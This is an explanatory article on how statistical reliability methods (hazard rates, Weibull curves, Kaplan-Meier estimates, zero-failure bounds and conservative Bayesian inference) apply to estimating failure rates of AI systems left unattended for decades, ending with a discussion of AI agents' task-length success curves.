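# Estimating the failure rates of AI systems left running unattended for years or decades

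## What does a failure rate mean for an AI system that nobody is watching?

A machine's failure rate is the chance, per unit of time, that it fails next, given that it has worked until now. Engineers estimate such rates for pumps, memory chips and aircraft. The mathematics they use first helped nineteenth-century insurers set premiums on ships and lives, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the statistics handbook published by NIST, the US standards agency. Statisticians have only recently begun to apply the same methods to AI, mostly to systems with people nearby.

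An unattended system runs without anyone repairing, retraining, updating or routinely checking it. It might be a classifier that listens for leaks along a remote pipeline, or the software that steers a probe between planets. The builders can test such a system for weeks or months before they leave it. After that, its sensors and processors age, conditions become less like those in the model's training data, and the first serious failure may well be the last, because nobody comes to fix it. Nobody notices wrong outputs either, whereas in an office a colleague who spots an absurd answer acts as a safeguard, usually without anyone having planned it.

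### Failure, conditions and evidence

NIST's risk management framework for AI uses the international definition of reliability, which is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval and under given conditions. A bare figure such as "99.9% reliable" doesn't specify the required performance, the interval or the conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and documented evidence. For an AI system, the conditions include its users, the kinds of input it will receive, the tools it depends on, and the attacks it should withstand.

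They add that the evidence holds only while those conditions stay materially the same. An operator who changes a prompt, a model or a tool should retest whatever the change affects. With an unattended system, the conditions may change even if the model stays exactly the same, and no one is there to renew the evidence when it goes out of date.

The absence of people also changes what counts as success. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a human reviewer. If there is no reviewer, the outcome depends on what happens by default. When a leak detector abstains, the effect is the same as reporting no leak, unless its designers gave it a safe fallback such as closing a valve.

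### Hazard and survival

The technical name for the failure rate is the hazard, written h(t). It is the rate at which units of age t fail, counting only the units that have survived to that age. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, which holds for an instant and may be different a moment later. Adding up the hazard from the start of service to age t gives the cumulative hazard, H(t). The survival probability S(t), the chance that a unit has not failed by age t, follows from it:

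S(t) = exp(−H(t))

The exponential comes from repeated multiplication. In each short interval of length dt, a fraction h(t)dt of the surviving units fails, so the number of survivors is multiplied by 1 − h(t)dt. The product of these factors approaches exp(−H(t)) as dt shrinks.

If a system has a constant hazard of 1% a year for 20 years, its cumulative hazard is 0.01 × 20 = 0.20, and its probability of surviving is exp(−0.20), or about 0.82. Its chance of failing within 20 years is therefore about 18%. This is slightly less than 20% because a system that fails in year three is no longer at risk in year twelve.

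Strictly, the hazard describes the first failures of items that nobody repairs. For machines that people repair and return to service, NIST uses a separate quantity, the repair rate, which counts repeated failures of the same unit. The hazard is the right quantity for an unattended system because nobody repairs it. But most field data on AI come from systems that people kept fixing, and this mismatch affects nearly every available number.

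A constant hazard means that age makes no difference, so a nineteen-year-old unit that still works is as likely to fail in the next year as a new one. A falling hazard is typical of a population with some defective units, which fail early and leave the sound ones. A rising hazard indicates wear-out. The "bathtub curve" combines all three. The hazard falls over the first few weeks or months as defective units fail, stays flat for a long period, then rises as materials degrade. NIST describes this pattern as common across mechanical and electronic equipment.

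The bathtub curve is a rough guide, and its proportions vary. *ETL 1110-2-560*, a technical letter from the US Army Corps of Engineers, shows a much longer flat stretch for electrical devices than for mechanical ones. Some equipment shows little wear-out within its service life. The maintenance researchers Nowlan and Heap, cited by the building design reference site WBDG, concluded that retiring equipment at a fixed age had little or no effect on its failure rate, whatever the age. Nobody has established that the curve describes a trained model, which has no moving parts and no materials to fatigue.

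The Weibull distribution covers all three shapes with one formula:

H(t) = (t/s)^k

Here s is a scale, the age by which about 63% of units have failed, and k determines how the hazard changes with age. The hazard is constant when k = 1, falls with age when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. At k = 2 it grows in direct proportion to age. In a NIST example about car fuel pumps, k is 1.5 and s is 8,000 hours of use. A car that runs 800 hours a year puts 4,000 hours on its pump in five years, so H = 0.5^1.5 = 0.35, and about 30% of pumps fail. Over 20 years, H = 2^1.5 = 2.83, and 94% fail. Someone who had watched only the first five years and assumed a constant hazard would have predicted 76% by then.

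### Units that have not failed yet

Reliability records are nearly always incomplete, because some units are still working when a study ends and only a minimum is known for their lifetimes. Statisticians call such records censored. The standard way to use them comes from *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Kaplan and Meier, 1958), which showed how to estimate survival without assuming a constant hazard, a Weibull curve or any other shape. The method calculates, at each failure, the fraction of units then under observation that survived, and multiplies these fractions together.

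Suppose an owner sets out five identical monitoring stations. Two fail, the owner retrieves two others in working order for unrelated reasons, and the fifth is still running when the study ends.

| Age (years) | Event | Units observed just before | Fraction surviving | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Failure | 5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Retrieved, working | 4 | – | 0.80 |
| 5 | Failure | 3 | 2/3 | 0.53 |
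| 6 | Retrieved, working | 2 | – | 0.53 |
| 8 | Study ends, still working | 1 | – | 0.53 |

The estimated eight-year survival rate is 53%. Discarding the three censored stations would leave only the two that failed, giving an estimate of zero. Treating all three as though they had lasted eight years would give 60%. In an example from Kaplan and Meier's original paper, a test of 1,100 items in two batches gives a two-year survival rate of 12.7% when calculated properly. Leaving out the 250 items that were still working when their observation ended after one year gives 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call absurd.

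The method has two limits that matter for long forecasts. First, it gives no definite value beyond the longest observation. After year eight in the table, survival lies between zero and 53%, and only an assumption about the shape of the curve can narrow that range. Second, it assumes that units leave the record for reasons unrelated to how long they would have lasted. Kaplan and Meier warn that this assumption "deserves careful scrutiny". If the owner tends to bring home stations whose outputs have begun to look odd, the stations left in the field will make the design look more reliable than it is.

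### Calendar time, operating time and number of tasks

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of use over which they are counted. For an AI system, exposure can be measured in at least three ways. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) suggests that cycles of use may suit AI systems better than calendar time, with calls to the algorithm as the natural unit for software and miles for a self-driving car. That is sensible for a system in steady use over a few months. Over twenty years, calendar time also matters, because several causes of failure act even when the machine is switched off.

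Some causes of failure depend on calendar time. The world drifts away from the training data, attackers improve, and metal corrodes whether or not the system is running. Heat and electric current wear a processor mainly while it has power, so that damage depends on operating hours. Other causes depend on the number of tasks. Each write wears flash memory slightly, each note an agent stores enlarges its memory, and each new input may be one the model gets wrong.

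A failure rate can be stated per calendar year, per operating hour or per task, and converting between these requires knowing how heavily the system is used. A camera station that wakes for one hour a day and classifies one image a minute accumulates about 7,300 operating hours in 20 years, less than one year of continuous running, and processes about 438,000 images. If each image carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of a disabling error, the cumulative hazard from this cause is 0.44 and the chance of failure is 35%. Running day and night, the same station would process 10.5 million images over the same period and would almost certainly fail.

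When causes of failure act independently, their cumulative hazards add, even if each is measured on its own time scale. Estimating them separately and converting everything to years at the end is often convenient. But the independence needs checking. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of AI components without evidence that they fail independently, since agents built on the same model tend to fail together.

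An AI system's failure rate may depend on the date as well as on the system's age. Kaplan and Meier's example assumes that survival depends on how long an item has been on test, whatever the calendar year, which may be fair for a vacuum tube. But two copies of one model installed five years apart reach the age of three in different conditions, and pooling their records would obscure the effect of the date.

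### When has a model failed?

Electropedia's *failure* (2017), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines failure as "loss of ability to perform as required". A pump that has stopped moving water meets this definition. A model usually keeps producing outputs in the same format and at the same speed, but a growing share of them may be wrong.

One definition of failure in SEBoK, a systems engineering reference, is the inability to perform "within previously specified limits" (*Failure (glossary)*), so whether a model has failed depends largely on the limit someone chooses. Suppose a classifier starts at 95% accuracy and loses half a percentage point a year. The same classifier fails in year ten if the limit is 90% and in year twenty if it is 85%. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) call crossing such a threshold a "soft" failure in *Bridging the Data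 Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*. They point out that recording only the crossing discards the history of decline before it, which is the data a forecaster would most like to have.

An average failure rate can also hide what kind of failure to expect. A model with 99% accuracy may fail at random on one task in a hundred, or it may handle almost everything correctly but fail every time on one rare type of input. The second model would seem flawless until that input appeared, then fail repeatedly with nobody there to route the work elsewhere. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize the usual scores for AI agents for hiding this difference and for counting a formatting slip and a deleted file equally as one error. They tested 15 models released over 24 months for consistency across repeated runs, tolerance of disturbances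 and awareness of their own likely errors, and found that reliability in this sense had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. Their tests repeat tasks over a short period, so they don't measure how reliability changes over years of operation. For contrast, the researchers cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which specifies both how severe the error is and the operating time over which it is counted.

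Silent errors are the worst kind for someone estimating a failure rate. They are hidden failures, which have already happened but are discovered only when someone checks the system or needs it. Reliabilityweb's *How would you describe the concept of hidden failure?* gives the example of a boiler that normally runs below 180 pounds per square inch, with a safety valve that should open above 200. The valve has stuck shut, but nobody finds out while the pressure stays normal. A leak detector that can no longer recognise a leak has the same kind of failure, and its daily message of "no leak" is still usually correct. If the system is inspected regularly, the failure is at least known to have happened between two inspections, but otherwise it could have happened at any time since installation.

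### How few records exist

Counts of reported AI incidents cannot give a probability of failure because, as Zheng and colleagues explain, nobody knows how many systems were in use and many incidents go unreported. The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from the press, held 878 incidents by the end of 2024. In 2021 Hong and colleagues examined 126 of its entries and judged 72 to concern reliability; 29 of those involved deaths or injuries. Such reports are still useful for learning how systems fail.

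Road tests of self-driving cars in California show how much the denominator of a failure rate matters. Companies there must report the miles their cars drive and each "disengagement", when a car leaves autonomous mode. For December 2017 to November 2019, Pan and colleagues counted 224 disengagements for Waymo and 58 for Zoox, or 0.083 and 0.593 per thousand miles. Waymo had nearly four times as many disengagements as Zoox, but about a seventh of the rate. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month over the period and Pony AI's by about 14%, while Waymo's and Zoox's showed no clear trend. These figures don't carry over easily to an unattended system, because the companies were still developing their software, a human driver sat in every car, and a dangerous manoeuvre that the driver let pass was not counted.

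Those two years of driving are among the best field data available. They form part of DR-AIR, a public repository that Zheng and colleagues set up because researchers had so little to work with: developers put accuracy and speed first, universities lack test facilities, and companies keep their failure data private. The rest of its original contents consists of

- the cleaned-up incident reports,
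- 252 results from experiments on classifiers with unbalanced training data,
- records of an image classifier under deliberate attack, with retraining between rounds,
- simulated drives of 20 seconds each, with errors injected into the car's perception software,
- collision reports from the same California programme.

Zheng and colleagues found no data on AI degradation, meaning a gradual decline in performance over time. In September 2026, Pan and colleagues noted that the DR-AIR repository still had no data on agents built from language models. The repository's longest field record covers two years, while an unattended system might have to run for twenty. It also contains no case of an AI system that people installed, left alone and followed until it failed.

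## How long must a test run without a failure to show that failures are rare?

The builders of an unattended system have almost no field records, so they depend on tests done before they leave. The best possible result is a test with no failures. Such a test can rule out high failure rates, and a short calculation gives the highest rate that remains plausible. It can't show that the rate is zero, because a system with a low rate would usually pass too.

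### The zero-failure bound

If every copy of the system fails at the same constant rate λ, and the copies on test have a total exposure of T, then by the survival formula the chance that none of them fails is exp(−λT). This chance drops to 5% when λT reaches ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. A system with a failure rate above 3/T would therefore have had at least a 95% chance of failing during the test. If nothing failed, engineers can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T, which is called the zero-failure bound. For 99% confidence, the bound is ln 100/T, or about 4.6/T.

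A confidence level of 95% means that a system whose failure rate is above the bound would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The chance that a system that passed is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on how many of the systems tested are above it.

Suppose the owner wants each unit to have a 99% chance of surviving 20 years. Then exp(−20λ) = 0.99, so λ must be about 0.0005 a year, and the test needs 3/0.0005 = 6,000 unit-years without a failure. Other targets work the same way:

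| Chance of surviving 20 years | Highest acceptable rate per year | Failure-free unit-years, 95% confidence | Failure-free unit-years, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.035 | 86 | 133 |
| 90% | 0.0053 | 570 | 870 |
| 99% | 0.0005 | 6,000 | 9,200 |
| 99.9% | 0.00005 | 60,000 | 92,000 |

To finish a 6,000-unit-year test in six months, the builders would have to run 12,000 copies. Running 100 copies for six months would give them 50 unit-years. If none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.06 failures a year, and a unit with that rate has a 30% chance of lasting 20 years.

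One failure during the test raises the requirement for showing 99% survival from 6,000 to about 9,400 unit-years. If the people checking the outputs catch only half of all failures, they need 12,000 unit-years without a noticed failure to show 99% survival. Under the formula, 6,000 copies running for one year count the same as 300 copies running for twenty, which is right only if the failure rate stays the same as the copies age.

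### Safety levels and life-critical software

Engineers who build safety equipment have dealt with this arithmetic for decades. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels, each with a maximum probability of dangerous failure. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, worked out how much failure-free running would support each level for a function that operates continuously:

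| Safety integrity level | Maximum failures per hour | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | The same in unit-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 thousand | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 |

A 99% chance of surviving 20 years requires a failure rate of no more than about 0.0005 a year, or about 6 failures in 100 million hours. This is stricter than level 3 but looser than level 4.

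As Ladkin points out, the standard applies these limits to whole safety functions, including their hardware. It sets no such figures for software, whose failures it classes as systematic rather than random. Littlewood (2000) argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that a program can still have a failure rate even if it fails every time on certain inputs, because it is uncertain when such an input will next turn up. The same reasoning applies to a frozen model that always gives the same output for the same image.

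Flight-control software has a much stricter reliability target. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or an average of 10 billion hours before a failure. The expected wait for the first failure is about 114,000 years with ten copies on test and about 114 years with 10,000 copies.

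The two NASA researchers looked at whether reliability-growth models could shorten the testing. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the bug and run it again, and the model extrapolates the trend in the failure rate. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running. For five other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

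A further problem, even when the target is modest, is that the last fix may have introduced a new bug. The earlier history gives no information about that, so Littlewood considers it prudent to treat the program as new after every fix and count only the failure-free running time since then. By the same reasoning, developers who retrain a model because it failed in month five of a test should restart the count.

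The other hope was redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the assumption of independence, and Butler and Finelli show why a test can't confirm it. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the system should fail about three times in 10 billion hours. If versions actually failed together once in 10 million hours, that estimate would be about 300 times too low, yet a test lasting a hundred years would probably show no joint failure.

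The available evidence goes against independence. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independent versions would have. One reason is that different programmers make similar mistakes. Another is that some inputs are harder for all versions, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. A vote among several AI models trained on similar data may well improve reliability, but nobody could say by how much without testing the whole system.

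### What earlier beliefs can add

Builders usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics can use that knowledge, which the zero-failure bound leaves out. One starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then shifts the probabilities towards the rates that best fit the test result.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, first worked out the case of an observer with no useful prior knowledge, who considers every value of λ equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the plausibility of each value has shrunk by a factor of exp(−λt₀), because high rates would probably have produced a failure by then. Averaging the survival probability exp(−λt) over what remains gives the chance of a further t hours without failure:

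R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for six months without failing has an even chance of running for another six months, and a 2.4% chance of running for another 20 years. To raise the 20-year chance to 99%, the observer would need to see the system run for 1,980 years without a failure. That is about a third of the 6,000 unit-years above, because here the average chance of survival has to be 99%, whereas the earlier calculation required 95% confidence that the chance was at least 99%.

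Littlewood and Strigini concede that an observer is unlikely to be totally ignorant about a system before testing it. They therefore also asked what the observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after a thousand hours without a failure, that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours. In one prior that leads to this conclusion, the observer already gives the system a 46% chance of lasting that long, so the test raises the chance by only about four percentage points.

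A developer's track record gives only limited support for a strong belief that its next product will meet its target. If all n earlier products met their targets, and the observer knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore give a 92% chance. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

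Conservative Bayesian inference can be used when an assessor has only partial beliefs about the failure rate. For example, an assessor may have grounds for being 90% sure that a system meets its design goal, but none for choosing a full probability distribution over all possible failure rates. The method considers every prior consistent with the stated belief and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

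Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied it to self-driving cars. Let ε be the failure rate that the designers aim for, θ the assessor's initial confidence that they have achieved it, and p the higher rate that the assessor would accept. With no failures in the test, the worst prior places probability θ exactly at ε, and all the rest just above p, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no worse than p is at least

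θ / (θ + (1 − θ) exp(−(p − ε)n))

American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the ordinary zero-failure bound, showing with 95% confidence that a car is at least that safe takes 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million.

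For the 20-year target of 0.0005 failures a year and a design goal a hundred times lower, the same formula gives about 1,500 unit-years for the confident assessor and 10,300 for the doubtful one, compared with 6,000 from the zero-failure bound. Even the confident assessor would need 3,000 copies to finish in six months. No amount of failure-free testing can justify a bound below the design goal, because under the stated belief the true rate could be exactly equal to that goal.

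Confidence of 90% in an unattended AI system would be hard to justify. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest checking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, later turned out to be free of safety faults. For cars, they rely most on simple backup systems without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. A remote station could have a similar backup, but for the trained model itself, nobody has collected the historical record the method requires.

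Salako and Muhammad (2025) continue work on the method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They derive the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in the future, which is closer to what the owner of an unattended system wants to know than a bound on the failure rate.

### When tests resemble each other

All the calculations so far assume that the tests are independent. A thousand images of the same pipe taken on the same afternoon are not independent tests, because a model that handles the first image correctly will probably handle the rest correctly too.

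Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, work out the worst case for an assessor who has some doubt that the tests are independent. In one example, the assessor is initially 75% confident that a safety system fails on no more than one demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on no more than one in 10,000. As successful tests accumulate, the worst-case confidence in this claim rises at first, then falls and keeps falling however many more tests succeed.

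A very long run of successes has two possible explanations. The first is that the system is as good as the assessor believes. But even a good system with a small failure rate should eventually fail, so this explanation becomes less likely as the run grows. The second is that the tests are all alike, which may be because the cases are too easy or the checking procedure misses failures. One success then more or less guarantees the others, and a mediocre system could produce the same run, so this explanation doesn't become less likely with more tests.

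Confidence doesn't collapse in this way if the system might have no faults, because a perfect system would also produce an endless run of successes. Even then, an assessor who starts out 70% sure that the software is perfect, with a 5% suspicion that the tests are positively correlated, can never become more than about 93% confident. Salako and Zhao consider perfection plausible for a simple nuclear protection system but not for the software of a self-driving car, which relies on machine learning. Perfection isn't plausible for a leak classifier either.

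Oddly, a few isolated failures can leave the assessor more confident in the long run than no failures would. They show that the tests can produce failures, that somebody notices them, and that one failure doesn't set off a string of others. Builders who see a perfect score on a long test might therefore plant known faults to see whether their checks catch them.

### Modest claims and "proven in use"

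Measurement is still useful when the target is less extreme. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that even an estimate within a factor of ten helps engineers decide which part of a system to improve. If they assume an absurdly low failure rate for the software, as some do, they will spend their effort on the mechanical parts. About 4.6 million tests without a failure show, with 99% confidence, that the failure probability is at most one in a million. Ashmore's test environment ran 320 tests a second on one processor core, so 4.6 million tests would take about four hours.

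A test this long is practical for software that answers separate requests, because a computer can generate requests much faster than they arrive in service. Software whose failures depend on hours of running would need 4.6 million hours of testing, which isn't practical. Many AI tasks consist of separate requests. The camera station that classifies 438,000 images in 20 years would need to get about 130 million test images right to show, with 95% confidence, a 99% chance that no classification error will disable it in that time. At 100 images a second, the test would take 15 days.

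Checking the results then becomes the hard part, because someone has to know the right answer for 130 million images. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, made the same point about their own earlier paper. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, and doubts about the simulator and the answer key had become more important than the number of tests. They also explained that the limit on what anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available for it, although their earlier paper was often read as setting a fixed limit.

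The software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Littlewood reports that after extensive testing and analysis of the code, the experts would accept only a claim of one in 1,000, partly because the tests did not statistically represent real demands. Engineers then re-examined the safety of the whole plant and found that one in 1,000 was enough. Showing a rate of one in 10,000 with 99% confidence takes 46,000 demands without a failure, and engineers ran a test of that kind after the plant was licensed.

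A developer may also argue that existing software is "proven in use", citing the hours customers have logged. IEC 61508 has an annex on this, which Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, found sparse and sometimes misleading. They describe a client with 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, more than three times what level 3 seems to require. Those hours don't support the claim, because an operating system retains information as it runs, so its behaviour depends on everything that has happened since it started up. Each complete run, from start-up to shutdown, therefore counts as one test, and the same sequence of inputs will hardly ever occur again.

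The statistics apply to software that returns to a known state after each task, as many reactor protection systems do. A classifier that processes each image independently can meet this condition, but an agent that carries notes from one task to the next can meet it only if each test covers the whole period from one reset to the next.

Ladkin and Littlewood also require that somebody has detected and recorded every failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that recording the type of failure also matters. If a log records that a monitor was wrong but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data cautiously.

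### The same inputs in the future

Every method described here assumes that the system will receive the same mix of inputs in service as it did in the test. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two mixes must be identical, and they give an example of how a small difference can cause failures. A particular combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which its normal safety function stops working. The developer's records contain no such cases, because nobody counts maintenance as use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though its inputs otherwise match the records.

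Some conditions are so constant that nobody thinks of them as inputs. In another of their cases, a developer had assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Testing with a normal GPS signal would not have revealed this dependence, however long the program ran without failure.

A very small change in what the camera station sees can make it much less reliable. Suppose the model passes the test of 130 million images. Later, one image in a million shows something that did not exist when the builders collected the test set, perhaps a new type of pipe fitting, and the model makes a disabling error every time. The chance of 20 years without a disabling error is then about 65% instead of 99%. A larger test set from the same period would not have revealed the problem.

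Butler and Finelli note in a footnote that if the chance of failure changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission, with the system in the state it would have reached by then. For year nineteen of an unattended system's life, testers would need aged hardware, the memory the system would have accumulated, and a sample of that year's inputs, which don't exist yet.

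## Can a rate measured over months be carried forward over decades?

A failure rate measured in the first year also holds for year nineteen only if it stays constant, or changes in a way that somebody can predict. Suppose that 1% of a fleet of monitoring stations fails in the first year. Weibull curves of any shape k can fit that result, but they lead to very different forecasts:

| Age (years) | Failed if k = 0.5 (falling rate) | Failed if k = 1 (constant rate) | Failed if k = 3 (rising rate) |
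|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 4.9% | 72% |
| 10 | 3.1% | 9.6% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 4.4% | 18% | nearly 100% |

All three curves have a cumulative hazard of about 0.01 after one year. By year 20 it has grown by a factor of 20^k, which is 4.5 for the first curve, 20 for the second and 8,000 for the third.

The timing of failures within the first year gives some information about the shape of the curve. Half of that year's failures come in the first three months if k is 0.5, in the first six months if the rate is constant (k = 1), and in the first nine and a half months if k is 3. A fleet of 100 stations would have about one failure in the year, too few to distinguish the curves, but a fleet of 10,000 would have about 100, enough to show the shape clearly.

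A failure pattern measured over months might not last for decades. Suppose a million unattended stations have a constant failure rate of 1% a year, and each also has a seal that perishes with age, following a Weibull curve with k = 8 and a scale of 12 years. The expected number of seal failures in the first year would be 0.002. The first year's data would fit a constant rate almost perfectly and lead to a forecast of 18% failures in 20 years. But the seal alone would disable 63% of the stations by year 12 and practically all of them by year 20.

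### Testing more copies doesn't make them older

The zero-failure bound treats 6,000 copies tested for one year the same as 300 copies tested for 20 years only because it assumes a constant failure rate. If 300 copies all last 20 years, the builders can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of such units fail within 20 years, whatever the shape of the failure curve. If 6,000 copies all last one year, the builders can only limit the cumulative hazard in the first year, to 0.0005 at the same confidence. The limit this implies for failures over 20 years depends on the Weibull shape parameter k. It is 0.2% if k is 0.5, 1% if k is 1, 18% if k is 2, and 98% if k is 3. Testing more copies for one year would tighten the first-year limit without providing direct evidence about older units.

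Although the builders can run twenty years' worth of images through the system quickly, they can't speed up changes in the outside world.

### Separating ageing from a changing world

Even a complete twenty-year record can be hard to apply to the next system. Suppose all the stations in a fleet start on the same day, and their failure rate is 1% in the first year and rises by 10% a year. The stations may be wearing out, or their surroundings may be becoming less like the training data. Ageing might also raise the rate by 25% a year while easier conditions lower it by 12% a year. Because the stations' age and the calendar date advance together, the record fits each explanation equally well.

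Whether the failure rate rose because of ageing or because the world changed may not matter for forecasting the same fleet's next few years, because that forecast depends only on the combined trend. It matters a great deal for a second fleet of the same design, installed ten years after the first. If the cause was ageing, the new fleet starts at a failure rate of 1% again, and about 44% of it fails within 20 years. If the cause was the changing world, the new fleet starts at 2.6%, and about 77% of it fails in that time. The cause also matters if one of the trends stops, since the world may become more stable while corrosion continues.

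Installing stations in different years gives the owner units of different ages on the same date. But stations made in different years may also have different chips, or models trained on different data. Demographers and epidemiologists call this the age-period-cohort problem. For stations that go into service in the year they are made, it can be written as an equation:

log(failure rate) = constant + a × age + p × date + c × year of manufacture

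A system's age is the date minus its year of manufacture. The predictions therefore stay the same if we add any amount to the slopes for age (a) and year of manufacture (c) and subtract it from the slope for date (p). No amount of data can determine all three slopes, so the owner has to assume something, for example that the year of manufacture makes no difference.

The problem affects only steady trends. If stations of every age start failing in the same month, the cause is probably external. If every fleet's failure rate starts rising when the fleet is eight years old, the cause is more likely wear.

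AI systems have an advantage here because a model's weights can be copied exactly. The owner could keep a twin of the field station running at home and, ten years later, load the original weights onto fresh hardware with an empty memory. If the twin and the fresh copy do equally badly on current inputs, the model no longer suits the world. If the twin does worse, its hardware or accumulated memory is probably responsible. The owner could also replay inputs recorded in the first year through the twin, which would show the effect of ageing on unchanged inputs. These tests would miss some of the wear, because a twin at home isn't exposed to the field station's weather.

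### A failure rate can fall while no unit improves

A fleet's failure rate can also mislead because some systems in the fleet are more likely to fail than others. Suppose 900 of 1,000 stations are sound and fail at a constant rate of 1% a year, while the other 100 have a hidden flaw and fail at a constant 50% a year.

| Age (years) | Sound stations working | Flawed stations working | Failure rate of the fleet, per year |
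|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 882 | 37 | 3.0% |
| 5 | 856 | 8 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 814 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 737 | 0 | 1.0% |

The fleet's failure rate falls by more than four-fifths because the flawed stations fail and leave the fleet, although no individual station becomes more reliable. Statisticians use the term frailty for hidden differences like the one between flawed and sound stations. A station that has lasted five years is less likely to fail than a new one because it is more likely to be sound.

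In this example, assuming a constant rate is too pessimistic. About 5% of the stations fail in the first year. If that rate held, 63% would fail within 20 years, but the true figure is 26%. The early failure of frail stations can also hide wear in the sound ones. If the sound stations' failure rate rose steadily from 1% to 2% over ten years, the rate for the whole fleet would still fall for almost seven years. Projecting that decline forward would give the wrong rate for every station still running.

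### AI agents and the length of a task

Researchers have recently had a dispute about frailty in AI agents. It started with a measure from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human working time of tasks that it completes half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t:

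S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The best model in the original study had a horizon of 59 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, treated agents' success rates as a survival curve, with human working time in place of age. He found that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work fitted the data about as well as METR's formula, with one fewer parameter. This would be expected if a long task were a chain of small steps and an error at any step ruined the whole task. Doubling a task's length would then square the chance of success, and an agent would succeed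 99% of the time only on tasks about 1/70 as long as its 50% horizon.

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found that k was below 1 for every model. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He reported that k was about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. If so, agents do better than he had thought on tasks longer than their horizon and worse on shorter ones. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, a constant rate implies 99% success on tasks of about 35 minutes, while k = 0.6 implies it only on tasks of about two minutes. On 160-hour tasks, the chance of success is 6% with a constant rate and 20% with k = 0.6.

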